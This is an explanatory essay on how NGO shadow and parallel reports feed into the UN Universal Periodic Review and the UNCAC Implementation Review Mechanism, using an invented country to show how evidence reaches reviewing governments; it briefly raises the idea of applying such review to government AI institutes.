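# Civil society shadow reports in government peer reviews, and whether they could check government AI institutes

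## What government peer review is, and what a shadow report adds

In a government peer review, states assess another state's conduct against a standard that all of them have accepted. Pagani writes in *Peer Review* that the aim is to help the reviewed state improve its policies, adopt good practice and comply with the rules it has agreed to. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose experience Pagani studied, conducts dozens of these reviews every year. Two other peer reviews cover almost every country. In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), UN members examine one another's human rights records. In the Implementation Review Mechanism, the parties to the UN Convention against Corruption (UNCAC) examine how each of them carries out that treaty.

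Governments have reasons to be lenient with each other in such reviews. Nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) try to counter this by writing their own reports, called shadow reports, on the state under review. The same idea may extend to AI institutes, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. No international body appears to review these institutes, so both the official review and the shadow report are only proposals.

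### The parts of a peer review

Most peer reviews follow the same steps. The participating governments start from an agreed standard, usually a treaty. The state under review describes its own compliance, often by filling in a questionnaire. Other governments, the reviewing states, read that account and discuss it with the state's officials. They then write findings and recommendations, publish some or all of them, and later ask what the state has done about them.

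Peer reviews differ in ways that determine how much an outsider can learn or contribute. *Including civil society perspectives in UNCAC*, from the anti-corruption research centre U4, compares several mechanisms part by part. Some reviews, such as the African Union's review of its own anti-corruption convention, check only whether a state has passed the right laws. Others check whether the laws are applied. GRECO, the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, has looked at how police forces recruit, promote and dismiss officers. In the African Peer Review Mechanism, a broader review of governance, the government must gather the views of civil society for its self-assessment and draw up a programme of action with deadlines. In most of the anti-corruption reviews, the government may complete the questionnaire alone. Reviewers for the OECD's anti-bribery convention must visit the country, while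 the UPR takes place entirely in Geneva. The OECD group also publishes its full reports, each with a press release, whereas a state under the UNCAC review need publish only an executive summary. A state in the UPR reports on earlier recommendations at its next review, as the Center for Global Law and Justice's *Universal Periodic Review* explains. UNCAC had no follow-up mechanism when U4 made its comparison.

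Review by independent experts can look much like government peer review. Each of the main UN human rights treaties has a committee, called a treaty body, to which governments send periodic reports. The committee questions the government's delegation and then publishes its observations. The difference is that the questions come from independent experts rather than other governments. The committee on racial discrimination has 18 such experts, who serve four-year terms and are chosen partly for their acknowledged impartiality, according to the Center for Global Law and Justice's *Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination*. States nominate and elect these experts, so their independence has limits. Still, their awkward questions don't commit a foreign ministry in the way that a state delegate's would.

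Inspectors, by contrast, establish facts for themselves. The International Labour Organization's commissions of inquiry, for example, examine witnesses and do not depend on the state's cooperation. When peer reviewers visit a country, its government usually has a large say in whom they meet. Even treaty bodies have been careful to distinguish their visits from investigations. The UN committee on economic and social rights asked to visit the Dominican Republic "not to investigate but merely to hold a more effective dialogue", its chairperson said (United Nations, 1994).

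Finally, peer review differs from a court, whose judgments bind the parties. Peer reviewers can only make recommendations, which the state may reject in the UPR. They have no investigators and no power to compel, so the review depends on how much the reviewing governments know and whether they are willing to raise it.

### How NGOs came to answer governments' reports

A shadow report is a nongovernmental body's report on the matters that an official review covers. The University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Shadow Reporting to UN Treaty Bodies* says that it can raise issues the government has left out and point out where the government may be misleading the UN committee. Strictly, a shadow report responds to a report by the state. The Civil Society Academy uses "alternative report" for one that NGOs write without having seen the state's report, perhaps because the government is late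 or never wrote one. People use these terms loosely, though, and anti-corruption groups tend to call the same thing a "parallel report".

Shadow reporting grew up around the treaty bodies and has no clear founding date. *Implementing international human rights norms* (2012) explains why: the treaties give NGOs no explicit role, so each committee worked out its own habits as it went. In the early days of the UN's human rights work, some people argued that only information from the government concerned should count. All the human rights bodies rejected that view in practice, according to *Interim report on updated study by Mr. Philip Alston* (1993), which the UN General Assembly had requested.

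P.H. Kooijmans, a Dutch professor of international law, was the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture when he spoke at a symposium in Amsterdam in November 1989. In his paper, printed in Stichting NJCM-Boekerij's *Role of Non-Governmental Organizations in the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights* (1989), he called the UN "virtually completely dependent" on NGO data for its monitoring, because there was generally no other data within easy reach. The notable exception he gave was the US State Department's annual survey of human rights practices. Treaty bodies needed such data to judge a government's own report. But Kooijmans could not use most of the allegations of torture that reached him, because they lacked details he needed before he could put a case to a government, such as the victim's name, the date or the place.

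The Dominican Republic provides an early documented case, though not necessarily the first. *Dominican Republic*, by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, recalls that the committee considered the country's initial report in 1990 and found the government's information on a number of issues insufficient. The committee was particularly concerned about allegations of forced evictions. The government later sent a letter denying any large-scale evictions in violation of the treaty. In May 1994 a committee member, Mr. Simma, told his colleagues that information from an NGO "flatly contradicted" the denial, according to the committee's *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (1994). The committee returned to the evictions that November (Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, 1994), and its members visited the country in September 1997. The committee's *Report on the technical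 assistance mission to the Dominican Republic* describes the visit.

It is hard to say how much of this the NGO's information caused, since the committee had worried about evictions for years before the letter came. But the letter was a flat denial, and without another source the members would have had little to challenge it with. The process was also slow, with seven years between the first review and the visit.

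Other committees were more cautious about using NGO material. On 13 August 1991, the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination decided that its members, as independent experts, must have access to all available sources, "governmental and non-governmental". Under the same decision, the committee's suggestions and general recommendations still had to be based on its examination of what states had submitted (United Nations, 1992). An NGO's report could therefore prompt a question but could not, at least formally, be the basis of a recommendation. Ten years later, members confirmed their right to consult all relevant sources (Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, 2001). NGOs gave them information in informal meetings outside working hours, which members could choose to attend (Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, 2003).

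Alston, who chaired the committee on economic and social rights, found much the same informality across the treaty bodies in 1993. Members of all the committees received information from NGOs fairly freely, but the written procedures did not yet reflect this. He thought that government delegations mostly did not know what NGOs had told a committee about them, or which NGO had said it. Small local groups, especially in developing countries, had the worst access, although they were often the best informed. He wanted the committees to be more open about this. He did not propose that NGOs take part in the dialogue itself, because he feared it would turn into a "slinging match" between a government and its critics. He preferred separate sessions beforehand.

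Practice has since moved a fair way toward what he wanted. According to U4, the treaty bodies now invite written submissions directly from civil society, publish them unless the writers want them kept confidential, and hold closed meetings with NGOs before the formal session.

NGOs also send shadow reports to peer reviews such as the UPR, as the Asia Pacific Forum describes. The report may be identical to one sent to a treaty body, but its readers are now other governments. Treaty body members mostly lacked facts, which an NGO could supply, whereas a reviewing state may well have the facts already from its own embassy and prefer not to mention them.

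### Why reviewing states go easy

Leniency means a milder judgment than the evidence supports. It can come from at least four sources, each illustrated below with an invented everyday example.

- **Alliance.** A government reviews a partner in the same defence pact and passes over police violence that it would condemn elsewhere.
- **Expected return favours.** A government whose own review falls next spring praises a state that will then be among its reviewers.
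- **Dependence.** A small country that receives a third of its budget from a donor has to review the donor.
- **Courtesy.** A delegate works every week with the official across the table and does not want to embarrass her in front of the room.

Courtesy is the most benign of these and probably the hardest to remove, because the procedure relies on it. In a speech, Australian Treasury's *Peer review in the context of regional …* (2019), a former vice-chair of the OECD's Economic and Development Review Committee said that peer review needs "a high degree of trust and respect". Officials who expect to be attacked will not speak frankly. He added that neighbouring countries can also have old grievances, so a neighbour may be too harsh as easily as too soft.

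Leniency may involve collusion or deference, which people who complain about soft reviews often confuse. In collusion, two delegations agree beforehand to ask each other only easy questions. Deference needs no agreement; a delegate from a small aid-receiving country may soften her question to a donor because she can foresee what a hard one might lead to. The hope of a return favour can lead to either, depending on whether anybody has spoken about it. Both produce mild questions on the public record, so a soft review is not in itself evidence of a deal. A rule can forbid vote-trading and similar deals, and a leaked message can expose them, but neither remedy works against deference, because a rule can't forbid tact and there is no message to leak.

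### An invented case

Suppose a treaty requires its parties to bring every arrested person before a judge within 48 hours, and a country called Arland is under review. In its self-report, the government quotes its statute, which sets the same limit. A lawyers' association in Arland has checked the registers of twelve police stations and found that 300 of 900 people arrested last year waited more than a week. It publishes the count as a shadow report, which three reviewing states, Belmark, Corvia and Dunmere, receive.

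Belmark has no embassy in Arland, and its delegate knows only the statute. He would have congratulated Arland on its law, but the lawyers' count leads him to ask about the twelve stations instead. This is the most basic way a shadow report can help, and it works only if the count is sound. Kooijmans warned that repeated false allegations harm the UN official who passes them on, and Belmark's delegate runs a similar risk. Arland may also reply that the lawyers belong to the opposition. Kooijmans's answer to this objection was that the people whom the police mistreat are often members of the opposition, so their politics do not make the claim untrue.

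Corvia's embassy has known about the delays for years, but its delegate has kept quiet because she cannot quote confidential cables and does not want Corvia to be the only accuser. Now she can ask Arland to comment on a published count by Arland's own lawyers. She learns nothing new from the report, but it gives her a source she can cite and a polite way to raise the matter. That may be enough for a delegate to speak up if courtesy was the main thing holding her back.

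Dunmere buys most of its gas from Arland. Its delegate reads the shadow report, believes every figure in it, and praises Arland's legal reforms. Nobody in Dunmere follows the session, so his silence does his government no harm, while a hard question might do it a good deal. A longer report with better evidence would not change what he says, because he already believes this one. He might speak up if a newspaper or an opposition party in Dunmere asked why he had not. The lawyers can send them the figures but can't make anyone there take an interest.

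## How outside reports enter the Universal Periodic Review

The lawyers in the invented Arland could also send their count to the Universal Periodic Review, which covers all of a state's human rights obligations. Each of the 193 UN members is reviewed about every four and a half years, and the process takes roughly a year from submission to the adoption of the outcome. For Ireland, outside groups had until 10 April 2026 to submit reports for a review due on 10 November, according to the *Civil Society Guide to Reporting under the Universal Periodic Review (UPR)* from the country's human rights commission, IHREC. The UN Human Rights Council, which runs the UPR, normally adopts the outcome four or five months after the review. Brazil, for instance, was reviewed in November 2022 and its outcome was adopted in March 2023, according to Humanists International's *Relevant UPR Deadlines for Member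 Organizations* (2023).

### What a group may send

Almost any organization may submit a report. Technical guidelines from the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2015), include NGOs, national human rights institutions, research institutes, regional organizations and human rights defenders among the "stakeholders" in a review. According to a guide on UN Azerbaijan's website, NGOs can submit without consultative status, which is accreditation from the UN's Economic and Social Council. Arland's lawyers would need that status only if they wanted to speak at the end of the process.

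In the current cycle, a group writing alone may submit up to 2,815 words and groups writing together may submit up to 5,630, according to UPR Info (2022), an organization that helps NGOs use the review. Each group may send one submission of its own and one joint submission, and may contribute to other joint submissions.

Training slides from the Global Protection Cluster (2022), a humanitarian network, compare joint and individual submissions. A joint submission adds weight to a concern and makes states more likely to turn it into a recommendation. An individual submission is quicker to draft because fewer people have to agree. Well-known organizations often write alone because they are certain that the UN office's summary will include them. A local lawyers' association can't be certain of that, so it would probably do better with partners. Annexes don't count toward the word limit, so the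 lawyers could attach their figures for each of the twelve police stations.

### What counts as credible

The UN Human Rights Council set out the procedure in its 2007 resolution 5/1. One paragraph says that, besides the official documents, the Council should consider "credible and reliable information provided by other relevant stakeholders". The paragraph doesn't define "credible" or "reliable", or say who decides whether information qualifies. In practice, the UN human rights office makes the first judgment when it decides what goes into the summary. The training slides advise groups to give first-hand findings, use concrete examples and explain their method. Arland's lawyers should therefore state who read the police registers, which months they covered and how they measured a wait.

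A submission that meets this standard is still not guaranteed to have any effect. In the same resolution, the UN Human Rights Council described the review as "an intergovernmental process". Governments should consider what outsiders tell them, but they do not have to repeat it.

Resolution 16/21, the UN Human Rights Council's *Review of the work and functioning of the Human Rights Council* (2011), gave outside groups a more specific task by encouraging them to report on what a state had done about the recommendations it accepted in its previous review. Reviews were to focus partly on this from the second cycle on. If Arland has already accepted a recommendation on prompt court hearings, the lawyers can present their count as evidence of whether it has acted on that recommendation.

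### Ten pages for everyone

Reviewing states receive three documents. The government under review writes the national report, and the Council encourages it to consult widely at home first. The UN human rights office writes the other two, each of at most ten pages. One is a compilation that draws on the findings of treaty bodies, the UN's independent human rights experts and other UN agencies. The other is the stakeholder summary, which condenses the outside submissions. A national human rights institution can have its own section in the summary if it fully meets the Paris Principles, the UN's standards of independence for such bodies.

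The UN office has to cut a lot to produce its ten-page summary. Human Rights Watch's *Civil Society Call for Scrutiny of United States' Rights Record* (2026) counted 192 submissions on the United States. If each came from a single organization and ran the full five pages, the office would have to summarize 960 pages, with about 19 submissions sharing each page of the summary. Few countries draw that many submissions, but even a tenth as many would get only about half a page each. Arland's lawyers might hope for one sentence saying that 300 of 900 people arrested had waited more than a week to see a judge. The summary would probably leave out their explanation of how they counted, which a delegate who doubts the figure would need.

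Their count could also appear in the compilation if they had earlier sent it to a treaty body that used it in its observations. The reviewing states would then receive it as a UN finding, which Arland would find harder to dismiss as the work of the opposition.

### From a sentence to a recommendation

A government that has never met the lawyers can read their sentence in the official summary. Suppose an official in Belmark's foreign ministry has to prepare a statement on Arland, where Belmark has no embassy. She reads the three documents, notices the line about the 300 people, and drafts a recommendation that Arland bring everyone it arrests before a judge within 48 hours. Belmark's delegate then reads the recommendation out in Geneva.

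The lawyers can also lobby a reviewing state directly. Two months before the review, they might visit Corvia's embassy in Arland and leave a one-page note with the count and a draft recommendation. If the embassy passes the note on and the ministry agrees, Corvia's delegate may make the recommendation almost unchanged, even if the UN office left the count out of its summary. Lobbying also lets the lawyers report events that happened after the submission deadline. Ireland's timetable left seven months between that deadline and the review, long enough for a government to change the law or arrest the people who wrote the submission.

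NGOs can brief many governments at once at the pre-sessions, informal meetings that UPR Info organizes about a month before the reviews. Gianni Magazzeni, who was the UN office's UPR chief from 2017 to 2023, writes in his foreword to Lane's *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK* (2026) that delegates attend the pre-sessions in good numbers and that civil society comes through "loud and clear". He knows the process well but is also one of its keenest advocates. A group that cannot afford the trip to Geneva will depend more on embassies in its own country and on the summary.

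Delegates seldom have reason to say who suggested their wording. A recommendation that resembles an NGO's text may have come from the summary, a meeting or the government's own embassy. This complicates the work of researchers who compare submissions with recommendations.

### A dialogue among governments

The review is a three-and-a-half-hour meeting in Geneva. The state under review presents its record and answers questions, some of which other governments have sent in advance. The 47 members of the Human Rights Council formally make up the working group, but any UN member may speak. Three of the Council members, known as the troika, help run the review and prepare the report on it.

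NGOs may attend the reviews but not speak. *Achieving Universality*, a draft book chapter by Lane and Storey, describes how this came about. While governments were negotiating the rules in 2006 and 2007, the International Commission of Jurists, an NGO, wanted civil society to take part throughout, including in the reviews. It warned that a dialogue between states alone "might lead again to political tensions" and leave the substance aside. The governments agreed to involve NGOs but limited the dialogue to states.

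Governments also have little time to speak. Magazzeni puts the average review at 280 recommendations from about 105 states. Three and a half hours divided among 105 speakers is two minutes each, and the state under review needs part of that time too. Under resolution 16/21, a speaker who runs over loses the microphone. On these averages, each government makes two or three recommendations, so the lawyers' proposal competes with every other human rights problem in Arland for one of Corvia's. It has a better chance if it fits in one sentence.

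Governments used Tajikistan's review on 5 November 2026 for praise, criticism and requests. According to Human Rights Watch's *Tajikistan* (2026), member states praised the country for ratifying the UN disability convention and passing an anti-discrimination law. Germany spoke of torture, repression of civil society and a lack of judicial independence. France asked for an independent investigation into the deaths of civilians in Badakhshan, an autonomous region where police reportedly killed up to 40 people in May 2022. More than a dozen states urged the government to let civil society organizations work unhindered. Rights groups also raise most of these subjects, but that alone does not show where the delegates got them.

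### The answer and the last hour

The state then decides which recommendations to accept. It can "note" the others, which means it does not commit to carrying them out. Magazzeni says governments usually spend three or four months consulting on the decision. Under resolution 16/21, the state should give its position on every recommendation in writing, preferably before the Council meets to adopt the outcome.

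Governments differ widely in how many recommendations they accept. Tajikistan accepted 172 of 234 in 2021 and noted the other 62. Israel accepted 70 of 240 in 2018 and noted the other 170, according to Lane and Storey. A high acceptance rate may mean that a government is willing to change, that its reviewers asked for little, or that it can easily make promises without keeping them. Human Rights Watch says that Tajikistan has failed to carry out key recommendations since 2021, and that its authorities closed more than 500 NGOs in 2022 alone.

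Adoption takes one hour in a full session of the Council. The state speaks first, then its national human rights institution if that body meets the Paris Principles. Other governments and NGOs may also comment, but the NGOs need consultative status, as the Center for Global Law and Justice explains. Without that status, Arland's lawyers would need an accredited group to speak for them. It would also be too late to change the recommendations, which the government has usually answered by then. The lawyers could still point out in public that Arland had merely noted the recommendation on court hearings, and ask why.

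After that, the government is responsible for carrying out the recommendations it accepted. The Council encourages it to submit a voluntary progress report halfway to the next review. At that review, the lawyers can again count how many recommendations the government has carried out.

### The current cycle and the UN's money

The fourth cycle runs from 2022 to 2027. Its reviews have continued despite a severe cash shortage at the UN and are nearly complete. In December 2025, Al-Nashif, the UN's deputy high commissioner for human rights, warned governments that funding and staffing for 2026 would "drastically limit" the UPR secretariat's ability to deliver reviews on schedule (*Organizational session for the 20th cycle of the Human Rights Council*, 2025). By 9 February 2026, her office had received only 20 per cent of its approved budget for the year, according to *UN financial crisis* (2026),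 a list of the cuts that the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an advocacy group, last updated in March.

In 2025 the Human Rights Council shortened its own sessions by cutting speeches in general debates to 90 seconds and capping interactive dialogues with experts and officials at an hour and a half. It kept both limits for 2026. Neither limit applies to the three and a half hours in which states review one another, and ISHR's entries for 2025 and 2026 list no cut to that time or to the length of UPR documents. Reviews still took place in November 2026, so the warning has not come true in its worst form. But the UN human rights office writes both the compilation and the summary, and with fewer staff it may read long submissions less closely.

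### When the state stays away

The Council holds that a review cannot go ahead without the country concerned, but it can go ahead without a national report. Cabo Verde in 2008 and Comoros in 2009 submitted no report, and both still attended their reviews. Cabo Verde apparently lacked the capacity to prepare one.

Israel was the first state to miss its review. It had broken off relations with the Council in March 2012, after the Council ordered a fact-finding mission on Israeli settlements, and it did not appear for its review on 29 January 2013. After months of diplomacy, it attended a rescheduled review on 29 October, so the dialogue that the outside submissions were meant to inform took place nine months late.

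The United States went further in August 2025, when it announced that it would not take part in its review. It submitted no national report and did not attend the session on 7 November. The Council called on it to resume cooperation and postponed the review for a year. The United States was absent again on 10 November 2026. The Council's president closed the session after a few minutes, in which only the Netherlands, Cuba and Spain spoke, according to ABC Color's *La ONU reprocha a EEUU su negativa a someterse a su examen* (2026). No state had failed to appear twice before. A State Department spokesperson called the Council an "irredeemable body", according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN body agrees to postpone review of U.S. rights record* (2026). The Council has moved the review to 18–29 January 2027, as Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment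 Delayed* reported.

Governments have therefore had no dialogue in which to raise points from the submissions on the United States. Other governments had already drawn up questions for the United States, including some on the death penalty and abortion restrictions, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026). But the process has produced no recommendations for the U.S. government to accept or note. American groups have held side events and a "Peoples' UPR" in New York, but Lane and Storey do not consider these a replacement for questions from other states.

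A state can also drop out after the dialogue. Nicaragua received 279 recommendations in November 2024, then announced in February 2025 that it was leaving the Council. It never gave its position on the recommendations and stayed away from the adoption, which the Council has postponed twice. NGOs can still quote those recommendations at home. People in Myanmar are worse off because the Council has not set a new review of the country. The 2021 coup left two rival authorities claiming to represent it, and the Council is waiting for the UN General Assembly to decide between them. Lane and Storey found that, as of July 2026, the UN human rights office was not accepting submissions on Myanmar for this cycle.

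Resolution 5/1 gives the Human Rights Council little guidance on a state that refuses to be reviewed. Once all efforts to encourage cooperation have failed, the Council is to address "persistent non-cooperation" as it thinks appropriate. Rights groups want it to review the United States anyway and take their evidence. UN insiders fear that this could encourage other states to stay away too, leaving the groups to present their evidence "in a vacuum", according to a report by the US broadcaster NPR that Texas Public Radio republished. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) argues that postponement without consequences also encourages states to stay away. The organization wants the UN human rights chief to brief the Council on the United States in March 2027, with civil society taking part.

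Both sides have a point about incentives, and two American absences are too few to show which response would do more harm. Reviewing a state in its absence would at least put other governments' questions and recommendations on the public record. It could not produce accepted recommendations, which NGOs need to hold a government to its commitments at the next review. The briefing that Human Rights Watch proposes would not produce them either, but it would allow outside evidence to be heard without changing the rule that a state must be present for its own review.

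## How outside reports enter the review of the anti-corruption convention

The UN Convention against Corruption (UNCAC) came into force in 2005 without a review procedure. Governments added one, the Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM), at a conference in Doha in 2009. NGOs had lobbied for it, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)*. The Coalition, a network of NGOs, is now called the Global Civil Society Coalition for the UNCAC.

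The IRM has no counterpart to the UPR's stakeholder summary. The government under review largely decides whether the reviewers officially hear from its critics.

Suppose Arland, the invented country from earlier sections, has also joined this convention. Its law requires senior officials to declare their assets every year. A local anti-corruption group has found that 40 of 120 officials filed nothing last year and wants the reviewers to know.

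### Two reviewers and a questionnaire

Two other states, chosen by lot, review each party to the convention. One must come from the same region as the party and, if possible, have a similar legal system, according to the terms of reference printed in *Resolutions and Decisions* (2009) from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the IRM's secretariat. Two states may not review each other, which prevents the simplest exchange of favours. But the state under review may ask for a new draw twice, and more often in exceptional circumstances. Arland could ask for one if Belmark were drawn, and accept the draw if it were Dunmere, which depends on Arland's gas.

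The government must next fill in the self-assessment checklist, a detailed questionnaire on how it carries out the convention. It should "endeavour" to consult widely, but it may refuse to involve NGOs and may keep its answers unpublished.

Some governments consult civil society anyway. The UNCAC Coalition's *Meaningful, transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews* (2025) describes how a coalition of British NGOs wrote a joint response to the checklist and the UK government published the response. Rwanda put civil society representatives on its own team of experts, so they contribute to every step.

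Experts from the two reviewing states then carry out a desk review, in which they study the answers and ask for anything that is missing. According to the terms of reference, they work from the checklist and whatever else the state supplies, and may also use material from international anti-corruption bodies to which the state belongs. The terms don't list NGO reports, but they don't forbid a reviewer from reading one that arrives by email, and reviewers may put extra questions to the government. Belmark's expert could read the group's count and ask Arland how many officials filed a declaration last year.

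### The country visit

After the desk review, the reviewers can meet the government's officials, either in the country or at the UN in Vienna. The government may refuse both, which leaves the reviewers with documents, calls and emails. If it agrees to a visit, the terms of reference encourage it to include people from outside government but don't require it to. Arland could therefore host the reviewers for three days without telling the anti-corruption group about the visit.

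Few governments go that far. UNODC reported in 2021 that 97 per cent of the country visits in the first four years of the second cycle had included meetings with "other stakeholders" (quoted in UNCAC Coalition 2022). But that term also covers businesses, and the figure doesn't reflect how long anyone had to speak or who else was in the room.

The UNCAC Coalition has found wide differences in how governments involve civil society in the reviews. Nigeria set aside three days for discussions with civil society, Mongolia three hours, and Portugal an hour for each organization. Switzerland gave groups three months' notice, while some governments gave so little that groups could not prepare properly. Some governments invited only friendly groups, or kept officials in the room while NGOs spoke, which made it hard for the NGOs to speak frankly in repressive countries. Austria, Namibia and Togo were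 among the countries that let reviewers meet NGOs without the government present.

A good visit may help an NGO more than anything in the UPR. In the IRM, the NGO has to persuade only two reviewing governments, and their experts may have a whole morning to go through its figures and ask how it arrived at them. But the government under review can prevent this by cancelling one meeting, whereas no state can keep a submission out of the UPR summary in that way.

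### A report that needs the state's consent

The reviewing experts write a country report of 80 to 300 pages, with UNODC's help, and an executive summary of 7 to 12 pages. The state under review must agree to both. If Belmark's expert writes that a third of Arland's senior officials ignore the law on declarations, Arland can object, and the two sides must then agree on wording. A criticism in the IRM can therefore disappear before anyone outside the review sees it, whereas a recommendation in the UPR stays on the record even if the state declines it.

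UNODC publishes the executive summary in the UN's six official languages. The full report stays confidential unless the state releases it, and the reviewers must keep secret whatever they learned during the review. The anti-corruption group in Arland might therefore never find out whether the reviewers used its count, and it would have no way to correct a mistake.

Under the original rules, a state also did not have to report its progress on the reviewers' observations until the next phase of the IRM. That phase begins in 2027, more than 15 years after the first countries were reviewed.

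### Public participation in the treaty and in its review

Article 13 of the convention obliges states to promote the participation of society in the fight against corruption, but the review's terms of reference only encourage states to let outside groups take part. The UNCAC Coalition thinks this falls short of the treaty. A government could reply that Article 13 concerns anti-corruption work in general and doesn't mention the review. The article's wording gives this reply some support, and the Coalition's *Resolution 11/2* itself appeals to the article's "spirit and intent".

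Reviewers examine how states carry out Article 13. By June 2026, 85 states had received recommendations on it, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Yearly NGO briefing on the margins of the 17th IRG* (2026). Common problems included weak access to information and little public say in decisions. The UNCAC Coalition's *Shaping the Next Phase of the UNCAC Review Mechanism* (2026) describes an analysis of more than a hundred country reports by Transparency International, an anti-corruption NGO. It found that reviewers had often looked at the law and paid too little attention to whether groups could work freely. Local groups could tell reviewers a lot about how freely they can work, but a state that keeps them out of public life can also exclude them from the review.

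NGOs face a stricter rule at the international level, where they may not attend official meetings of the Implementation Review Group, which oversees the IRM. The Group is an "open-ended intergovernmental group of States parties" that meets in Vienna at least once a year. It discusses common problems and advises the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all governments that have joined the convention. The Coalition argues that the convention's rules of procedure would allow NGOs to attend the Group's meetings as observers, but that governments have never applied those rules to the Group.

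NGOs instead get a yearly briefing held alongside the Group's session, which the UNCAC Coalition calls the only formal meeting that week open to civil society. About 70 people from civil society and governments came in June 2026. NGOs can also send written comments, as the Coalition did that May with its *Key Recommendations for a User-friendly, Comprehensive Self-Assessment Checklist* (2026).

This exclusion doesn't stop a group in Arland from contacting the reviewers, because the two reviewing states assess the country and the Group does not repeat their work. It matters more when governments discuss the rules of the review, because the NGOs that want better access are not there to ask for it.

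### How a parallel report is made

The Coalition has supported more than 50 parallel reports (the anti-corruption name for shadow reports) on countries such as Guatemala, Iraq, Kenya and Sri Lanka. They cover the two parts of the convention reviewed in the second cycle, prevention and the recovery of stolen assets. Most are about countries that receive foreign aid, because donors fund almost none elsewhere.

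Civil society groups writing a shadow report start from the convention's articles and compare what national law provides with what happens in practice. They interview officials and people outside government, and send freedom-of-information requests for statistics. They record what works as well as what doesn't, and end with recommendations.

In Arland, the law on asset declarations might satisfy the convention on paper. The group would ask the ethics office how many officials had to file, how many did, and how many the office penalized. If the office answered 120, 80 and none, the group would have a finding that a reviewer could check with a single question. An ethics official might then tell the group in an interview that the office has two staff and no power to impose fines, which would explain the figures and suggest a recommendation. If the office refused to answer, the group could report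 the refusal as a problem with access to information, but it would need another way to count the missing declarations.

After publication, the Coalition sends the main findings to the government's focal point (the official who coordinates its review), the country's diplomatic mission, the peer reviewers and other interested parties. Sending the findings directly to the reviewers partly makes up for the report having no place in the official documents. The reviewers still don't have to read the report, and the approach works best when the authors know who the reviewers are and when they will visit.

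### Five years instead of six months

The first phase of the convention's Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM) had two cycles. The first cycle began in 2010 and covered criminal law, law enforcement and international cooperation. The second, on prevention and asset recovery, was due to end in 2020, but governments extended it to June 2026. Each review should ideally take no more than six months.

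The Coalition tracks the reviews by asking governments and NGOs about their progress. In November 2025, it counted 77 completed reviews among the 192 parties to the convention. Another 102 were still in progress, 77 of which had already had their country visit, and the Coalition could not establish the status of the other 13. The count appears to cover the second cycle, since nearly all first-cycle reviews had ended long before.

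None of the 77 completed reviews finished within six months, and they took 5.3 years on average. Those of Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa were the quickest, at between one year and eighteen months, while those of Bolivia and Honduras took nine years. The spring 2026 edition of the UNCAC Coalition's *Meaningful, transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews* also lists Mexico among the slowest. The average excludes reviews that are still open, so it will probably rise as the slow ones finish.

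The UNCAC Coalition reported that the secretariat gave NGOs a higher count in June 2026, with 131 final executive summaries from the second cycle and 17 more awaiting approval. Some reviews will have ended in the seven months between the two counts. The secretariat was also counting summaries, which a state may approve before the full report is ready. On either count, dozens of states had not finished a cycle that began more than ten years earlier.

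According to the secretariat, the main causes of delay were late checklists and slow approval of summaries and reports. The government under review controls both. Ukraine was still finalizing part of its second-cycle checklist in May 2026, according to NACP, its corruption prevention agency, so its reviewers, Latvia and Paraguay, could not yet begin the desk review. Ukraine is at war, which is a better reason for delay than most governments have, but a government that dislikes the process can also delay it without formally refusing anything.

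Delay makes parallel reports less useful. If the group in Arland sends its count while the government is filling in the checklist, the figures may be five years old by the time the reviewers finish. If it waits for the visit, it may learn the date too late to write anything.

Of the 77 states that had finished, 48 had published the full report and only 13 the checklist on UNODC's country pages. Encouragingly, most released a report they could have kept secret. But the checklist would be more useful to NGOs during the review, because it contains the government's own account, which they could answer in their reports. The Coalition has obtained some unpublished checklists through information requests. Some governments told it they were reluctant to publish because the documents would give an outdated picture, but that is partly because the process takes so long.

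The Coalition also asks governments to sign its Transparency Pledge, a voluntary commitment to do more than the rules require. Signatories promise to publish the focal point's details, the schedule, the checklist and the full report. They also agree to involve civil society throughout, hold a briefing on the results and support NGO observers in the convention's subsidiary bodies, which include the Review Group.

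By November 2025, 42 states had signed, 23 of them since 2019. Costa Rica, Brazil, Ukraine and Morocco signed shortly before or during the December conference in Doha, so the total may now be a little higher. Only four states had fully complied: North Macedonia, Switzerland, Chile and the United States. The other 38 may not have broken their word, because a state cannot publish a report that its reviewers are still writing. But signing requires very little of a government, and the Coalition can't enforce the promise.

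### What governments changed in Doha

In December 2025, the Conference met in Doha again and adopted resolution 11/2, which sets the rules for the IRM's second phase. The table, based on the UNCAC Coalition's account, lists the clauses that matter most to outside groups.

| Subject | What the resolution adds | What the state may still decline |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | An annex to the country report for information on how the state involved outside groups, and for what they submitted | To consult anyone, to let reviewers consider outside material, or to put it in the annex |
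| Scope | Reviews cover action on earlier findings, other new measures, and how these work in practice | To share particular results; the state itself supplies the information on new measures |
| Calendar | UNODC compiles the dates of visits and expected completion for each meeting of the Review Group | To give its dates |
| Publication | Encouragement to publish all or part of the full report | To publish more than the executive summary |
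| Press release | UNODC can announce the executive summary in a short standard text | To ask for an announcement |
| Follow-up | A standard form on which states can report progress before each session of the Conference | To report at all |

The annex is the biggest change for groups that write parallel reports, because the first phase had no official place for their findings. It is still much weaker than the UPR's stakeholder summary, because the government under review decides what the annex contains. Arland could leave out the group's count of missing declarations and instead attach a list of the workshops it held. The annex is also part of the full report, which Arland may keep confidential.

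The calendar should help groups plan if governments supply the dates. UNODC would update it up to three times a year, so a group could send its information requests months before a visit. A government that wanted to avoid scrutiny would presumably leave its dates out, and the calendar would then not help NGOs in that country.

States could submit follow-up reports about every two years, when the Conference meets, instead of once in the next phase. The resolution doesn't provide for NGOs to comment on these reports. If Arland wrongly reported that it had strengthened its ethics office, the group there would have to publish a correction on its own.

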